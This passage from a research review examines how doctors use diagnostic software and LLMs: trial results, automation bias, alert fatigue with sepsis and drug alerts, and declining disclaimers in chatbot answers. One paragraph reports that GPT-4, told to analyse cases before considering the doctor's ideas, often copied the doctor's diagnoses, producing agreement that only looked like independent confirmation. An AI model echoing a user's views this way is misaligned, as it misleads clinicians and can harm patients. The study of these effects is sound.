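- Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 doctors, most of them French kidney specialists, difficult written kidney cases. One group then saw suggestions that GPT-5 had prepared in advance.
- Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, tested RaDaR, a small open-source model that they had trained on rare diseases. Both groups of doctors could search the internet, and one could also use RaDaR.
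- Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors interview simulated patients by voice. In some of the 260 consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. One of the researchers works for the company that makes it.
- Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors multiple-choice questions, then showed them an answer from Llama-4 Scout with its sources and let them change their minds.

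| Trial | Model | Doctors without it | Doctors with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with special instructions | 75% | 85% (model first), 82% (doctor first) | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chen and colleagues | RaDaR | 28% | 49% | – |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | – |
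| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout | 71% | 83% | – |

The rows can't be used to rank the models, because the cases and scoring differ. But in all five newer trials, doctors did better with the model, by 7 to 21 percentage points. The doctors and students in Friedman's study improved by six points.

A gain is more impressive if the doctors without the tool could use other help. In the kidney trial and the Spanish trial, the comparison groups had no outside help at all, which is not how doctors work. The rare-disease trial is more convincing on this point because it compared RaDaR with an internet search, and RaDaR did better by 21 points.

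That trial also shows why a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Doctors in the RaDaR group got 13% of their cases right unaided and 49% with help, an apparent gain of 36 points, but doctors who had only the internet also improved, from 12% to 28%. Similarly, the GPT-5 group in the kidney trial improved by 32 points between its first and final answers but finished only 20 points ahead of the comparison group. Its first answers were unusually poor, perhaps because the doctors knew that help was coming. Everett's baseline was also the first answers of doctors about to consult the model, and Chanda's trial had no separate comparison group, so both may overstate the gain. Friedman's six-point gain may be overstated too.

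*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises two meta-analyses from 2026, which found that clinicians do better on average on several measures of diagnosis when they use an LLM. The size of the benefit varies widely, and there is a substantial risk that bias and unpublished negative results have inflated it. One of the meta-analyses, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also found that clinicians using an LLM did not always outperform the LLM alone.

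None of the six trials in the table involved real patients. Isabel looked helpful on written cases too, but it made no detectable difference in Swiss emergency departments in the DDX-BRO trial. LLMs improved diagnosis on written cases more than Isabel did, so more of the gain may carry over to real patients, but it would take a trial like DDX-BRO to show that. The models in the table, including GPT-5, are also out of date.

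### Confident mistakes

Better average accuracy can come with a new kind of error. In Chanda's study, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the model's advice and abandoned 23 right ones. That is a much better ratio than Friedman's two to one. The abandoned answers were not spread evenly, though. The doctors had rated whether the cited sources supported the model's answer, and this rating went along with a large difference in what they did next:

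| Situation | Doctor thought a source supported the model | Doctor thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on the sources was generally sensible, since the model was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors rating a question found a supporting source, and 66% of the time when they didn't. But when a wrong answer seemed well supported, about two-thirds of the doctors who had been right gave up their own answer. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the researchers didn't assign good or bad citations at random, so some doctors may have found the answer persuasive first and then judged the sources generously. Trials that plant errors in the advice are a better test of cause and effect.

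Chen and colleagues also found that doctors in the RaDaR group expressed high confidence in 66% of their wrong answers, compared with 27% in the internet group. Doctors with RaDaR made fewer mistakes, but they were much less likely to suspect the ones they made. This matters because a doctor who has doubts orders another test or asks a colleague.

### Where the accuracy is lost

The gap between the model alone and the doctor using it has at least three sources. One is that the software never receives some of the findings. Chen and colleagues measured how much this can reduce accuracy by giving RaDaR either a patient's full hospital notes or just a list of standard terms for the patient's symptoms and signs. At one Beijing hospital, RaDaR's accuracy was 67% with the notes and 35% with the terms. At another, it was 73% and 29%. Doctors who used the early programs had to translate every patient's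 findings into terms in a similar way.

Most of the LLM trials avoid the problem because the case is already written, and Everett's team showed the doctors how to copy the whole text into the model. The Spanish trial came closest to a real consultation. Its assistant could prompt the doctor to ask something, but it had access only to the conversation between doctor and simulated patient, not to the underlying case.

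Advice can also arrive after the doctor has made up their mind. Doctors form their first ideas early in an encounter, and those ideas influence what they ask and how they interpret the answers. Hautz and colleagues cite an experiment in which 190 students and doctors produced better lists of diagnoses when they used Isabel early in a case than when they used it late. The residents in DDX-BRO therefore consulted Isabel straight after the examination, though even that may have been too late.

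Everett's results support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Overall scores were similar whether doctors saw the model's opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors who saw it first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to the patient.

Seeing the doctor's diagnoses first affected the model too. Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse the case before considering the doctor's ideas, but it didn't reliably do so. In a sample of cases where it had already received the doctor's three diagnoses, its own list included all three 48% of the time. When it hadn't seen any, its list included all three that a doctor had given for the same case only 3% of the time. A doctor who sees the two lists agree may take this as confirmation, but the agreement is weaker evidence if the model borrowed from the doctor's list.

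The largest loss in the kidney trial came at the last step, when doctors read a correct suggestion and did not use it. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong, even though the right diagnosis was on the screen. Riches and colleagues describe the same problem with older tools, citing two studies in which clinicians ignored a correct diagnosis suggested by Isabel or Iliad. That is easy to understand when a tool lists 50 diseases, but GPT-5's suggestions were short.

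Bentegeac and colleagues call this a failure of uptake and suggest that training and better presentation could reduce it. They cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which doctors who had taken a course on using AI scored 71% with an LLM, compared with 43% for those without one. Some resistance is also reasonable, because a specialist who sees an unfamiliar suggestion can't directly tell whether the case is among the 77% that the model gets right.

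On these cases, however, the doctors would have scored higher by copying GPT-5's answer every time. They had little need for scepticism, because bad suggestions turned only one of the 69 initially correct answers wrong. Miller and Masarie wanted doctors to select from what the program offered because the programs of their day made errors that a doctor could spot. When the model is right twice as often as the doctor, selecting can produce a lower score than copying. Lay users also do worse with the model than it does alone, though for partly different reasons.

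## Do clinicians catch the software's mistakes?

Clinicians often don't notice when the software is wrong. In two experiments, doctors who had the right answer abandoned it about a third of the time after seeing wrong advice. Experience usually helps, but doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI were still misled by planted errors. Explanations from the software have done little to help clinicians catch its mistakes.

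### Bad advice and missing warnings

Automation bias leads users to make errors of commission, where they act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

Electrocardiograms (ECGs, or heart tracings) provide a good example of commission, because the machines commonly print a suggested reading on the tracing. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 residents a short case and the same ECG. For 56 of them, the ECG included a false computer reading of acute ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The other 49 saw no computer reading.

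The two groups interpreted the tracing in much the same way, but 30% of the residents with the false reading recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. A study of their interpretations alone would have missed this effect. Even among residents who thought the tracing showed ischemia, the printout roughly doubled the share who recommended the procedure, from 25% to 54%. It may have made them surer of what they already suspected.

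Clinicians also miss the software's mistakes with real patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 patients in Swedish primary care whom ECG software had diagnosed with one of these two abnormal heart rhythms. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors corrected 53 of the errors but not the other 36, and 12 patients were inappropriately given blood thinners. *Black Box Warning* summarises another ECG study, in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of the false readings of atrial fibrillation. Some of these doctors might have made the same mistake without a computer, so some of the uncorrected errors may not be due to automation bias.

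Omission is easiest to see in mammography, where detection software marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays to keep readers from overlooking them. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) used mammograms from 60 patients, 30 of whom had cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had missed. Twenty professional readers saw the films with the software's marks, and 19 others saw them without.

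Nine of the cancers were on films that the software had left completely unmarked. Readers without the software called these patients back for more tests in 46% of readings, and readers with it did so in 21%. The figures were 54% and 33% after excluding cancers that were probably invisible to anyone.

The readers seem to have treated an unmarked film as reassurance, although the software's makers didn't intend it that way. The software put false marks on so many healthy breasts that a film with no marks looked safe. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers searched these films less carefully, while others saw the abnormality and decided it was harmless.

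Few readers seem to have realised how badly the software was doing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought its marks were more useful than in a previous trial, where the software had missed a much smaller share of the cancers. The researchers added the second group later and couldn't assign readers to the groups at random, which weakens the comparison. The software also missed far more cancers than the readers had reason to expect, which probably made the effect larger than it would be in a clinic.

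Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of error in one experiment. They asked 120 students in the last two years of medical school to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated computer system. Each case included one drug that was unsafe for that patient. In some cases the system had no alerts, in others its alerts were correct, and in others it failed to flag the unsafe drug and warned against a safe one.

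| Error by the student | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe drug (omission) | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Withheld a safe drug (commission) | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the errors. But the students did much worse with incorrect alerts than with no alerts, even though the researchers had told them the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check the built-in drug reference.

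### Counting right answers turned wrong

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, searched 13,821 papers from medicine, aviation and other fields and found 74 that met their criteria. Goddard gives the details of the review in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), where she pooled four medical studies, three of them on ECGs. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by a relative 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Clinicians made the error in 54% of cases with wrong advice and 42% with no advice.

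That 42% makes it misleading to simply count how often doctors agree with a wrong computer, because many of them would have been wrong anyway. Goddard considers the clearest measure to be "negative consultations", in which the user has the right answer, sees the advice, and changes to a wrong one.

Suppose a doctor answers 100 cases and gets 60 right. She then sees advice that is right in 80 of the cases. She corrects 12 of her wrong answers and changes 4 of her right answers to wrong ones, so she finishes with 68 right. Those 4 changes make her rate of negative consultations 4%, which is low partly because the advice was usually right. If the advice was wrong as often on the cases she first got right as on the rest, she saw wrong advice on only 12 of her 60 right answers, and she gave up 4 of those 12, or a third.

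The rate over those 12 cases shows how well doctors resist bad advice. The rate over all cases shows how much damage a tool does, and it will fall as software improves, even if doctors get no better at spotting the software's mistakes.

In the four studies that Goddard found with this measure, negative consultations made up 6% to 11% of all cases. Friedman's study of QMR and Iliad had the 6% figure. Goddard then ran her own experiment, in which 26 British GPs each prescribed for 20 invented patients, saw the software's advice, and could change their answers. The advice was wrong 30% of the time. The GPs changed 13.1% of their answers from wrong to right and 5.2% from right to wrong, which raised their accuracy from 50.4% to 58.3%.

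That 5.2% is 27 of the 520 answers. The GPs received wrong advice on 156 of the 520. If they were as accurate on these as on the rest, they would have started with the right answer in about 79. If all 27 changes from right to wrong came after wrong advice, the GPs gave up about 34% of those 79 right answers.

The figure was almost the same in the dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues, which used an LLM. Doctors gave up 17 of the 48 right answers (35%) for which the LLM gave wrong advice. The two studies used quite different software and tasks, and the numbers are small, so the match may be a coincidence. In both studies, doctors usually kept a right answer despite wrong advice, but not reliably enough to make that advice harmless.

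### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

The most direct test with a chatbot is a randomised trial from Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues (2026), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically, so they should be better than most doctors at catching a chatbot's mistakes.

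Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wanted, recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry on MedPath describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. The cases came in random order so that the physicians wouldn't spot a pattern. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the model.

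Three graders, who didn't know which group a physician was in, scored the answers on much the same points as in Goh's trial.

| Measure | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

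These averages understate how much the planted errors lowered scores, because only three of the second group's six cases contained them. If those physicians did as well on the three clean cases as the other group did, they scored about 62% on the three flawed ones, on both measures. They would still have named the right diagnosis in roughly six out of ten flawed cases, compared with nine out of ten when the advice was good.

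The course therefore didn't protect the physicians from plausible errors in advice they had chosen to read. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Older studies of training, which Goddard reviews, had mixed results. The evidence that training reduces complacency, the failure to keep monitoring a system, is clearer than the evidence that it reduces acceptance of wrong advice. Qazi's group has since tested warning cues on 72 physicians, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

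The trial also had no group working without GPT-4o. On the flawed cases, physicians received bad advice instead of the good advice the other group got. Some of the gap may be due to the lack of good advice, so the trial can't show whether these physicians would have done better with no chatbot.

With 44 physicians and six cases, the choice of cases could also have made a large difference. Half the cases contained errors, an artificial rate that could have made the physicians more suspicious than they would be at work, in which case the real problem is worse. Because the researchers planted the errors, the trial can't show how often GPT-4o would mislead a doctor in practice, let alone a newer model.

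### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

Experience has the clearest effect on whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, accuracy was about 80% in every group. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 46% among the very experienced.

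*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found a similar pattern in a small study of brain scans. Nine readers looked at scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms (bulges in an artery) that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without the AI.

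But skill does not always protect clinicians from the software's mistakes. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalyzed a trial in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms both with and without detection software. On average, the software made no significant difference. With it, the 44 readers who were less able to tell cancers from healthy breasts detected 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, but the six best readers detected 14.5 points fewer of the hardest ones.

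This was an exploratory analysis with only six readers, but the result has a plausible explanation. The software also missed most of the hard cancers. Weaker readers would have missed many of them anyway, so false reassurance could reduce the best readers' accuracy the most. Experts can also examine a false mark and reject it, but they have no reason to look again at a cancer the software hasn't marked.

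Confidence matters as well as skill. In one study in Goddard's review, physicians were more likely to accept the computer's advice when they were less sure of their own diagnosis. In Goddard's own experiment, GPs with less clinical experience changed their answers more often, but they were no more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. Few answers changed from right to wrong, so she could easily have missed a difference.

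There is little evidence that time pressure makes the bias worse, although it seems obvious that it would. Goddard planned to test this but dropped that part of the experiment because too few GPs took part. Lyell and colleagues interrupted some of their students mid-case and gave them longer, more complicated cases, and neither made a detectable difference. They didn't test clinicians at the end of a long shift. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists that among the conditions in which people are least likely to catch a machine's errors, along with juggling several tasks and using a system that has generally been reliable.

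Patients benefit when a chatbot makes fewer mistakes, but a doctor who has seen it get the last fifty cases right has less reason to check the next one.

Clinicians may not catch the software's mistakes even when they can see the reasons for its answers. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help, using an AI system for medical images that they had made systematically biased. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions, their accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI.

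Citations, another kind of explanation, didn't solve the problem in Chanda's trial either. Two other design changes, both from studies in Goddard's review, look more promising. In one study, people relied on a system more appropriately when it gave an updated confidence level with each piece of advice. The other suggested that describing a problem causes less bias than telling the user what to do about it.

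### People without training

A doctor has to be able to read an ECG herself to reject the software's false reading, and she has to know which diagnoses belong on a list to notice that one is missing. People who lack this expertise should therefore follow wrong advice more often, and the results for inexperienced radiologists fit that prediction. Parents have far less knowledge to check an answer against. They also usually ask because they are unsure, which may make them readier to accept the answer.

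Omissions are probably the hardest errors for them to catch. Suppose a chatbot tells the parent of the feverish four-year-old about measles, scarlet fever and common viruses but leaves out Kawasaki disease. A paediatrician might notice the gap, but the parent can't tell a complete list from an incomplete one and may feel reassured by the list, as the mammogram readers were by an unmarked film.

This prediction needs direct evidence, because the least experienced people in these studies were still medical students or professionals, and extending the trend to parents goes well beyond the data. Parents may also be more careful in some ways. In one study in Goddard's review, people who felt accountable for the outcome made fewer errors of this kind, and parents feel highly accountable for a sick child.

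Counting negative consultations could also make lay users look safer than they are. A parent who starts with no idea what is wrong has no right answer to give up, so they can't have a negative consultation even if they end up believing a wrong answer. A fair test has to compare clinicians with lay people directly, as Xu and colleagues did, and count wrong final answers as well as changes of mind.

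## What happens when most warnings are false?

Doctors dismiss most of the safety warnings their software gives them, and they are often right to. Serious problems are rare among the people a tool checks, so even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms. Serious illness is probably rarer among patients at home than in hospital, so a larger share of a chatbot's warnings to patients at home will be false. But these patients see far fewer warnings than a doctor does, and they may act on the first one.

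### Why an accurate tool gives mostly false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of seriously ill people whom a tool warns. Specificity is the share of everyone else whom it leaves alone. Suppose a tool scores 90% on both, and 10,000 people use it:

| | 1 in 1,000 is seriously ill | 1 in 10 is seriously ill |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill people | 10 | 1,000 |
| True warnings | 9 | 900 |
| False warnings | 999 | 900 |
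| Share of warnings that are true | 1 in 112 | 1 in 2 |
| Seriously ill people with no warning | 1 | 100 |

The tool is the same in both columns. In the left-hand column, healthy people outnumber the ill so heavily that a 10% error rate among them produces far more false warnings than the nine true ones. People asking from home probably resemble the left-hand group, and emergency patients the right-hand one. The rate of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, but most complaints people have at home do clear up without treatment.

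Even if better software raised specificity from 90% to 99%, only 1 in 12 warnings in the low-risk group would be true. Specificity would have to reach 99.9% for half of them to be true.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in real patients. The researchers ran a sepsis model at nine American hospitals without showing clinicians its scores. Sepsis occurred in 0.1% of the emergency patients rated "less urgent" on arrival and in 18.2% of those rated "immediate".

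In the less urgent group, the model was better at telling patients with sepsis from those without it. Given one of each, it scored the patient with sepsis higher 95% of the time, compared with 74% in the immediate group. Yet far fewer of its warnings in the less urgent group were true, about 4% compared with 34% in the immediate group, averaged over the possible alarm settings.

### The Epic sepsis alarm

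The model that Dutta's team tested comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals. It recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hospitals can set it to alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the first version before outside researchers tested it thoroughly.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested that version on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine. At the alarm setting studied, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate eight to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

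Doctors had also noticed many of the true cases already. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalizations it flagged.

Epic had reported much better results. Its developers identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that this trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

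The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same patients in four health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals.

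| Hospitals | Version | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Medicine, 2018–19 | 1 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 1 | 60% | 7% to 14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 2 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts Medicine, 2024 | 2 | 62% | 14.5% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the hospitals used different alarm settings and the Michigan study defined sepsis differently. The researchers chose the 60% setting to compare sites. But in every row, about three-quarters or more of the flagged patients did not have sepsis.

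These figures count each patient once, but a nurse may get several alerts about the same patient. When Wong and colleagues looked at individual scores, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alarms for every true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they checked the scores hour by hour.

Hospitals often mute the alarm for some hours after it goes off. This means fewer alerts, but it can also hide the ones that matter. When Tuttle's team simulated an eight-hour mute, the model became almost no better than chance at telling which patients would develop sepsis. They think this is because patients who develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and the mute then covers the hours when a true one would have sounded.

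### What doctors do with drug alerts

Most research on alert fatigue concerns warnings about prescriptions. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, usually by selecting a reason.

Clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts in the 17 papers reviewed in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006). Override rates have changed little since. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an average rate of 80% for drug interaction alerts. A smaller meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found an average of 90%.

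*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports the most extreme figures, with clinicians overriding 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts they received in 2023. There were 11 alerts for each patient who had any. Clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts even when the recorded reaction was life-threatening.

Overriding an alert can be justified, though. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. In many of them, experts judged whether the overrides were justified, and they approved of 29% to 100%, depending on the study. The doctors' most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble.

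Some overrides were dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines 496 overridden drug interaction alerts from the 62 primary care providers who overrode the most alerts. Reviewers considered 68% of the overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks including heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

Alerts can be useful even when doctors override most of them. Almost all of the studies in the review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reported better prescribing. If doctors ignore nine alerts and the tenth stops a dangerous prescription, the system may be worth having. The benefit to patients is less clear, because only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes.

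### An alert that doctors couldn't click away

If doctors ignore alerts, one solution is to make them impossible to ignore. Brian Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried this with the combination of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can cause bleeding. Strom called it one of the "very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

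According to Penn Medicine, researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to two groups. The first got a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The second got the hospital's usual intervention by a pharmacist. Clinicians in the first group dropped the order after 57% of alerts, compared with 14% in the second.

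After about six months, the university's ethics board halted the trial because the hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. None of them came to harm. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the hard stop would so obviously work that withholding it from anyone would be unethical.

Four delays in about 200 hard-stop alerts is a low rate, but this warning was unusually well chosen. Using hard stops for ordinary drug alerts, which are wrong far more often, would probably delay many more treatments.

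### Overload or distrust?

Clinicians might ignore alerts because they get more than they can read properly, or because they have learned to distrust them after finding that reading one is rarely worth the time. The distinction matters for patients, because a parent who consults a chatbot twice a year won't be overloaded but could still learn to distrust it.

The most detailed study is *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), which analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician received about 4,200 reminders a year, such as a note that a patient was due for a flu vaccine, and nearly 1,000 drug alerts. That is about 100 warnings a week. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

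Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. So if clinicians who get three per visit accept 20%, those who get four would accept 14%, and those who get five about 10%. The 30% drop applies to any extra reminder, whether or not it repeats an earlier one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year.

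The effect of extra reminders suggests overload. So does a randomised trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, in which each additional public health message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. Clinicians also dismissed nearly all drug alerts, although they received fewer than one per visit, which seems too few to be an overload. They did so perhaps partly because accepting a drug alert means changing a prescription, which is a bigger step than agreeing to a vaccine.

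Distrust better explains how doctors respond to repeated warnings, since a warning they have already considered is unlikely to be useful again. Outside medicine, too, frequent false alarms lower people's trust in a system and slow their response to it, which *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the "cry wolf phenomenon". One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said of a poor system, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

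Distrust would also explain why doctors keep responding to alerts that are specific to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians accepted 63% of the warnings, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024.

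Some findings don't fit the idea that clinicians learn from experience to ignore useless reminders, which would make acceptance fall over time. Ancker's team followed six new reminders and found an early peak and then a decline for only one, a flu vaccine reminder that probably became less relevant as the season went on. Clinicians may have distrusted the new reminders from the start because of the old ones. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports driving experiments in which people ignored the warnings whether or not they were reliable.

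The data seem to fit distrust somewhat better than sheer volume. The evidence is indirect, because Ancker's team didn't measure trust. They tested overload against desensitization, in which people stop noticing a warning they have seen many times, and concluded in favour of overload. But their version of overload includes the effort of sorting useful alerts from useless ones, so distrust and overload both suggest the same remedy, sending fewer useless alerts.

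### Disclaimers, "see a doctor" and frightening lists

A chatbot's warnings may take the form of a disclaimer, routine advice to see a doctor, or a frightening entry in a list of possible causes. The idea that patients would ignore these too is an inference, because the people who ignored alerts in the hospital studies were professionals at work.

Disclaimers had almost disappeared from AI models' answers to medical questions by early 2025. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released since 2022 500 questions of the kind patients search for, three times each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The four models from 2025 averaged 0.97%, with about 2% each for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash and none for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The study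 doesn't cover the newer models that have since replaced these.

The researchers counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They didn't count lines such as "consult your physician," so the results can't show whether chatbots have stopped sending people to doctors. They also used the companies' programming interfaces, which would omit any notice an app displays around the answer.

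Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. The research on alerts supports adapting disclaimers but gives reason to doubt the value of putting one everywhere. A disclaimer that reads the same after a question about a cold and a question about chest pain can't help the reader tell which is dangerous. The old disclaimers weren't well targeted. Across all years, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies. The study didn't test how readers responded to disclaimers, so it can't show whether anyone is worse off without them.

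Advice to see a doctor is closer to a hospital alert, because it is about the patient. A chatbot that ended every answer with it would never miss a serious illness, but the advice would be useless as a warning. Suppose the parent of the feverish four-year-old gets this advice on the first day, and the doctor finds a virus. On the fifth day the child has a rash and red eyes, and the chatbot repeats the advice. The parent has good reason to discount it, just when it matters. A warning that five days of fever with a rash and red eyes needs a doctor today would be harder to dismiss, because it gives a reason that didn't apply before.

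A list of possible causes can frighten people even if every entry is correct. For a headache, "brain tumour" may take up as much space as "tension headache", although it is far less likely. Health anxiety caused or worsened by online searching is called cyberchondria. Chatbots could plausibly cause it too, but research on doctors' alerts can't show how often they do, because the doctor who sees an alert isn't the one who might be ill.

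Another difference is that the clinicians in Ancker's study saw about 100 warnings a week, while a patient may see one in a year and act on it. The early harm from false warnings is therefore more likely to be needless worry and visits than fatigue. False alarms are also harder for patients to check. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert can walk over and look at the patient, but a parent may have to spend the night in an emergency department.

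The tool in the first example would warn 111 people without a serious illness for every person it correctly warned. That might be acceptable if the illness were meningitis and people went to a family doctor, but not if all 112 went to an emergency department, where they would delay care for each other and everyone else.

The many people who ask AI about their health at least monthly could still grow tired of false warnings. *Diagnostic tool or screening programme?* similarly argues that if healthy people repeatedly have to isolate because of false positive Covid tests, they may stop complying by the time infections rise.

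Research on public warnings about natural hazards offers a possible remedy. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, repeated false alarms can make people less willing to act, especially if they see each one as a failed prediction. Forecasters can keep their credibility by being open about uncertainty and presenting an alert as a sign of increased risk. A chatbot could do the same by telling the parent that most children with these symptoms have a virus, but a few have something that needs treatment within days.

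## How well do consumer tools judge urgency?

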